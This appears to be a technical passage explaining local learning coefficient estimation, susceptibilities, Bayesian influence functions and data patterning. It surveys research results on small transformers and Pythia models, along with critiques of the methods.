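Rescaling the steps addresses mixed curvatures by making steps short in steep directions and long in flat ones. Each test used a single chain of 50,000 steps with 90% burn-in and measured accuracy by the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ.

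On the special weights, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But with plain SGLD, many chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. They also ranked networks by their true coefficients more accurately, which is necessary for comparing estimates across training. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million and less certain at 100,000.

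Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD to AdamSGLD because its failures are easy to see. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jump to impossible values and its loss trace spikes, while AdamSGLD gets worse gradually.

The ranking was different on the small networks with generic weights, where SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD both consistently overestimated there, for reasons left unexplained in the paper. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate on generic weights but too low on special ones, and larger steps only made more chains fail. Nobody knows whether a trained language model's weights are more like the generic or the special ones. Deep linear networks also lack some forms of degeneracy found in other models, so good results on them don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

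Hitchcock and Hoogland used devinterp for one test on a language model, a transformer with four attention layers. They tracked the LLC of one attention head through training at four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD did, with fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned NaN, whereas plain SGLD could return a believable but wrong number. The true coefficients are unknown for this model, so the test shows that the estimates are consistent but can't show whether they are accurate. The results still make RMSPropSGLD a sensible first choice for large networks, and version 1.3 of the library supports it.

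### Why no theorem guarantees the result

Proofs that SGLD converges typically require that, far from the minimum, the gradient grows no faster than in proportion to distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks break this condition. The loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too fast.

For example, the loss w⁴ has gradient 4w³. With ε = 0.001 and nβ = 30, a step from any point more than about 5.8 from zero overshoots zero and lands even farther away on the other side. Each later step overshoots by more, and the chain diverges. Given unlimited time, random noise will eventually carry a chain that far. But nearly all samples lie within 1 of the minimum, and a chain of practical length will almost certainly never reach 5.8.

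This may explain why local estimates work in practice, but it isn't a proof. The theorem behind the estimator assumes a bounded region of weights, but the Gaussian pull doesn't impose a boundary. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the question of which region a chain effectively explores as a central open problem.

### An estimator that doesn't need the loss at w*

Part of the difficulty with unfinished training is the baseline, since the loss at w* isn't the lowest nearby. An alternative that Imai proposed in 2019 uses the variance of the sampled losses:

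λ̂ = (nβ)² · Var(L_n)

If the volume of low-loss weights follows a power law, the excess loss has mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)², so λ can be estimated from either one. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so the variance estimate doesn't require the baseline loss.

Minibatches inflate this estimate because their losses vary even when the weights are fixed. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across minibatches and nβ = 30, the noise adds 2.25 to the estimate. Cai's correction evaluates several fresh minibatches at each recorded set of weights, measures how much their losses differ and subtracts the noise. In a toy problem with a true coefficient of ½, the variance gave an estimate of 6.83 without the correction and 0.58 with it. Most of the remaining excess comes from the finite step size, which the correction doesn't account for.

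In Cai's five MNIST networks, the correction reversed the estimate's trend between epochs 40 and 100. The uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559 on average, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. At epoch 40, minibatch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate.

The method needs several extra forward passes per draw, and it still gives a bad estimate if the checkpoint hasn't reached a minimum. On a constant slope, the variance estimate is (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is as large as the usual estimator's error but positive. This makes the error harder to notice, because a positive value can pass for an ordinary LLC while a negative one is clearly wrong.

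## What research has found with these measurements

Most published work with these measurements uses small transformers whose parts researchers had already studied in other ways, so they can compare the measurements with what is already known about the network.

### The LLC during training

In the library's grokking notebook, Stan van Wingerden estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training. The estimates used only the training data, yet their curve closely followed the loss on the test data.

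SLT gives a reason to expect something like this. In Bayesian learning, the expected generalisation error is about λ/n for n examples, so a simpler solution should generalise better. But gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, and more training steps aren't the same as more examples, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the match. The overall size of the weights (their L2 norm) also follows nearly the same curve in this experiment and takes much less computation to measure, so the LLC adds little information here.

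The grokking notebook runs on devinterp. The papers discussed below use the same method but may not have used the released package. The version 1 page of *DevInterp* links to a list of papers that "either inspired or used" it, without separating the two. Timaeus staff, who had the internal software behind *DevInterp* 2.0, wrote or co-wrote most of these papers. The results are therefore evidence about the method more than tests of the released code.

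Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide training into stages. Their main model was a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve slightly and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a stage boundary at each plateau, where the slope was close to zero, regardless of how much the LLC rose or fell between plateaus.

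The method gave five stages, and they then looked for changes in the network that coincided with each one.

| Training steps | What the network learned | Evidence other than the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict from the current token alone | Its outputs came closest to the frequencies of token pairs near the end of the stage |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss on these sequences fell, and removing information about token positions began to do harm |
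| 6,500–8,500 | To look back at the previous token | Two heads in the first layer attended to it more |
| 8,500–17,000 | To continue repeated sequences | Two heads in the second layer became induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | No major change found | None |

An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between token positions. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again. Together with heads that attend to the previous token, it forms the induction circuit. Researchers at another organisation had described this circuit and ways to measure it two years earlier, so that part of the evidence doesn't depend on the LLC.

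The match between the stages and the changes is only approximate. Attention to the previous token started to rise in the second stage and kept rising in the fourth. Hoogland and colleagues also searched for changes after drawing the stage boundaries, which makes it easier to find one for each stage. Other training runs divided into similar stages.

Their other model had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a linear function from examples in its input. Its LLC fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000. During that time, many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. This made the output insensitive to many other weights, which may explain part of the fall. The model also got worse on unusually large inputs, although it kept improving on typical ones. Statistics computed from the Hessian showed no clear stage boundaries in this model. Existing theories of how networks develop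 mostly describe growing complexity, so they don't account for stages in which the LLC falls.

### Measuring one part of a network

A single LLC for the whole network shows when something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version for individual parts of the network. The refined LLC is the volume exponent for a chosen group of weights V, such as one attention head, with all other weights held at their trained values. The loss is measured on a chosen data distribution q′, which may differ from the training data.

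The estimator has to be changed so that SGLD updates only the weights in V, and both the gradients and the recorded losses are computed on data from q′. The definition assumes that no nearby setting of V has a lower loss on q′ than the trained one. This is a strong assumption when q′ is, say, computer code, because training minimised the loss on a mixture of many kinds of text.

Wang and colleagues applied the refined LLC to the 16 heads of the same 3-million-parameter transformer. They first classified the heads by behaviour, using their attention patterns and the effect of removing each one. They then ran a clustering algorithm on only the heads' LLC curves over training, and the resulting groups matched the types of head. In the second layer, the induction heads had low values, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences, or multigrams, had high ones. This agrees with the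 idea that the LLC measures description length, since a rule for copying what followed a token last time is shorter than a list of phrases.

The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on the training data, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed each head in turn, the model's predictions that worsened most without this one did involve more punctuation and special characters.

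The refined LLC also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described before. To measure how much information each head held about simple multigrams, they trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple ones, and used its output as the data distribution. At around 6,500 to 8,500 steps, the heads' LLCs on this data began to fall relative to those on ordinary text, especially in the first layer's multigram heads. This was surprising because removing those heads still mainly harmed multigram prediction. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supporting the second layer's prediction of complicated ones.

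They checked this in several ways:

- One first-layer head handled unrelated multigrams at step 8,500, but by the end of training it mattered mostly for closing brackets, like one particular head in the second layer.
- Interfering with the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to that second-layer head raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the predicted time. For simple brackets the effect was small by the end of training.
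- A score computed from the weights showed second-layer multigram heads reading more from first-layer ones as training went on.

None of these checks uses the LLC, so the case for the circuit is good even if the LLC estimates are inaccurate. Wang and colleagues expect the estimates to rank the heads correctly by LLC, but they don't claim that the values are accurate.

### A criticism from toy models

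A 2026 forum post argued that the LLC is not a reliable sign of circuit formation. Its author trained toy models of superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. These small networks had to pass several features through a two-dimensional bottleneck. The author tested whether the LLC could detect a sudden jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2.00.

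Only about a quarter of 20 runs with different random seeds showed the textbook plateau followed by a jump. When a clean jump occurred, the LLC at that point was consistently higher than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the features had appeared long before the jump, around step 700.

The author also varied how sparse the input features were. At a sparsity of 0.3, where the network keeps exactly two features and never enters superposition, the LLC drifted about three times as far over training as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The author concluded that general changes during training account for most of the drift, and that the LLC is useful only alongside other measurements.

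This is a good argument against assuming that any large change in the LLC means a new circuit has formed. However, Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus and then looked for other evidence, while Wang and colleagues compared the shapes of curves for different heads, so neither analysis relied on the total change. The sparsity experiment didn't directly test the stage method, which would require counting how often plateaus appear when nothing is forming. A network that learns two features has also learned something, so its LLC should change even without superposition.

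Some of the threefold difference between the two sparsities could also come from the estimation method. If sparsity is the chance that a feature is absent, features are present 70% of the time in one case and 30% in the other, so the loss is roughly 2.3 times as curved in the first along the weights that act on them. With the same γ and nβ, the pull towards w* lowers the estimate more in the flatter case.

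The finding about seeds is harder to dismiss, because a stage seen in one run may be an accident of that run. Repeating the analysis on a few more seeds is a weak test if only a quarter of runs follow the expected path. The early appearance of features also suggests that the LLC can miss events. Hoogland and colleagues accept this limit and expect only major changes to produce plateaus.

### Susceptibilities

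A susceptibility measures how a part of the network would respond to a small shift in the data. Suppose that a fraction h of the training distribution q is replaced by some other distribution q′, such as legal text. Write ΔL(w) for the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. The shift multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−nβ·h·ΔL), up to a constant, so weights that do badly on q′ become rarer. For small h, the average of any quantity φ(w) then changes by −nβ·h·Cov(φ, ΔL). Dividing by nβ·h gives the susceptibility:

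χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance is taken over the original, unshifted distribution, so one set of samples can predict the response to many different shifts.

For an attention head, φ is the increase in loss when only that head's weights move. Its average, multiplied by nβ, is the head's refined LLC. The susceptibility therefore describes how the head's complexity would begin to change as the data shifts. The shift can be as narrow as a single token y following a context x, in which case ΔL is the loss on that token minus the average loss.

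In an invented example, moving a head's weights raises the overall loss by 0.1 in one sample and 0.3 in another, while the loss on one token exceeds the average by 0.2 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.02, so χ = −0.02. Damaging the head makes the token less probable, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this "expression", and they call the opposite case, where damage makes the token more probable, "suppression". They judge the sign of χ after subtracting each head's average over all tokens.

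In version 2, `susceptibilities()` does a separate sampling run for each head and calculates the covariances from the stored losses. Baker and colleagues say these runs are the main obstacle to using the method on large models.

They tested it on the same 3-million-parameter transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. This gave a table with one row per token and one column per head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. The first pattern was nearly the same for all heads and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It separated the beginnings of words from the ends.

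The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads in the induction circuit from the rest. All five heads that earlier work had assigned to the circuit had positive values, and the other eleven had negative ones. If the signs were coin flips, a split this exact in both layers would occur about once in 16,000 tries. The same split appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. A third pattern was related to matching brackets, but less clearly.

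Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and linked tokens that drew similar responses from the model's attention heads. Their algorithm then searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens. It found 510 groups that people could interpret, including exponents in mathematical expressions, sentence openings such as "Finally", and commas in lists of email addresses.

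Gordon and colleagues compared the groups with features from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable pieces. About half of the groups had a matching feature. Some mismatch is expected because the autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and it is unclear how many of the unmatched groups are real structure that the autoencoders missed. The groups also remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are not quirks of one small model. For the same reason, they may reflect patterns in the text more than how a particular network works.

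Researchers have begun to use the method outside language modelling. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the loss on a dataset as φ and measures responses around distributions other than the training distribution.

### Bayesian influence functions

If φ is the loss on one example and the shift gives more weight to another, the same covariance measures how one training example affects a prediction. This is the Bayesian influence function (BIF):

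BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples. A negative value means that training more on example i would lower the loss on example j.

Classical influence functions address the same question using the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist at a singular minimum. At a regular minimum, the sampled weights spread out in proportion to that inverse, so the covariance matches the classical formula to leading order. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), Kreer, Wu and colleagues adapted the BIF to individual trained networks by adding the pull towards w*.

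Version 2's `bif()` runs the sampler once, records the losses on all the examples at every draw, and returns a matrix of correlations, either between tokens or between whole sequences. These correlations have the opposite sign to the formula above, so a helpful example has a positive value in the output.

Kreer and colleagues tested the BIF by retraining a small image classifier, with about 2 million parameters, on many random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures. They measured how well the predicted losses correlated with the real ones. The BIF performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence functions. It did slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. EK-FAC was about five times faster.

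The results for language models are weaker. In a fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M, the BIF predicted the outcome of retraining less accurately than EK-FAC did, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. The BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models they tested, but retraining those models would have taken too much compute, so nobody knows which method was more accurate. For Pythia-2.8B, they could show only that the strongest correlations made sense, such as those between "She" and the French "elle" or between "3" and "three".

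In slides for ICLR 2026, Kreer and colleagues say the method is limited to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data, and they list the choice of sampler settings as an open problem. The token limit arises because the method evaluates every example at every draw. With 2,000 draws, 50 million tokens require forward passes over 100 billion tokens. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that would take a processor sustaining 100 trillion operations per second about 69 days. In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland describes the trade-off as better scaling with model size and worse scaling with dataset size.

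### Choosing training data with susceptibilities

If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to data, researchers can also use them to find data that would produce a desired response. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They put the susceptibilities in a matrix and use its pseudoinverse to calculate the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired response.

Researchers changed the weight of tokens associated with the induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter transformer. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and doubling or quadrupling their weight made the heads form sooner. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since many of the tokens belonged to repeated sequences that induction heads help to predict.

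In a second, harder test, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, using data on which counting the brackets worked equally well. To see which rule each network had learned, they tested it on sequences with equal counts but wrong nesting, which the training data left out. Networks trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on these sequences. Adding training sequences that should make the nesting rule more complex reduced average accuracy to 0.4%, and all 100 retrained networks learned to count. Adding sequences meant to make the counting rule more complex raised accuracy to 50%, but the LLC measurements showed that they had mainly made the nesting rule simpler. The intervention therefore worked for a different reason than predicted, perhaps because the change in the data was too large for a first-order calculation.

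*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the approach to bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. It calculates a covariance for every pair of answers in the training data and uses these covariances to set each pair's weight in retraining.
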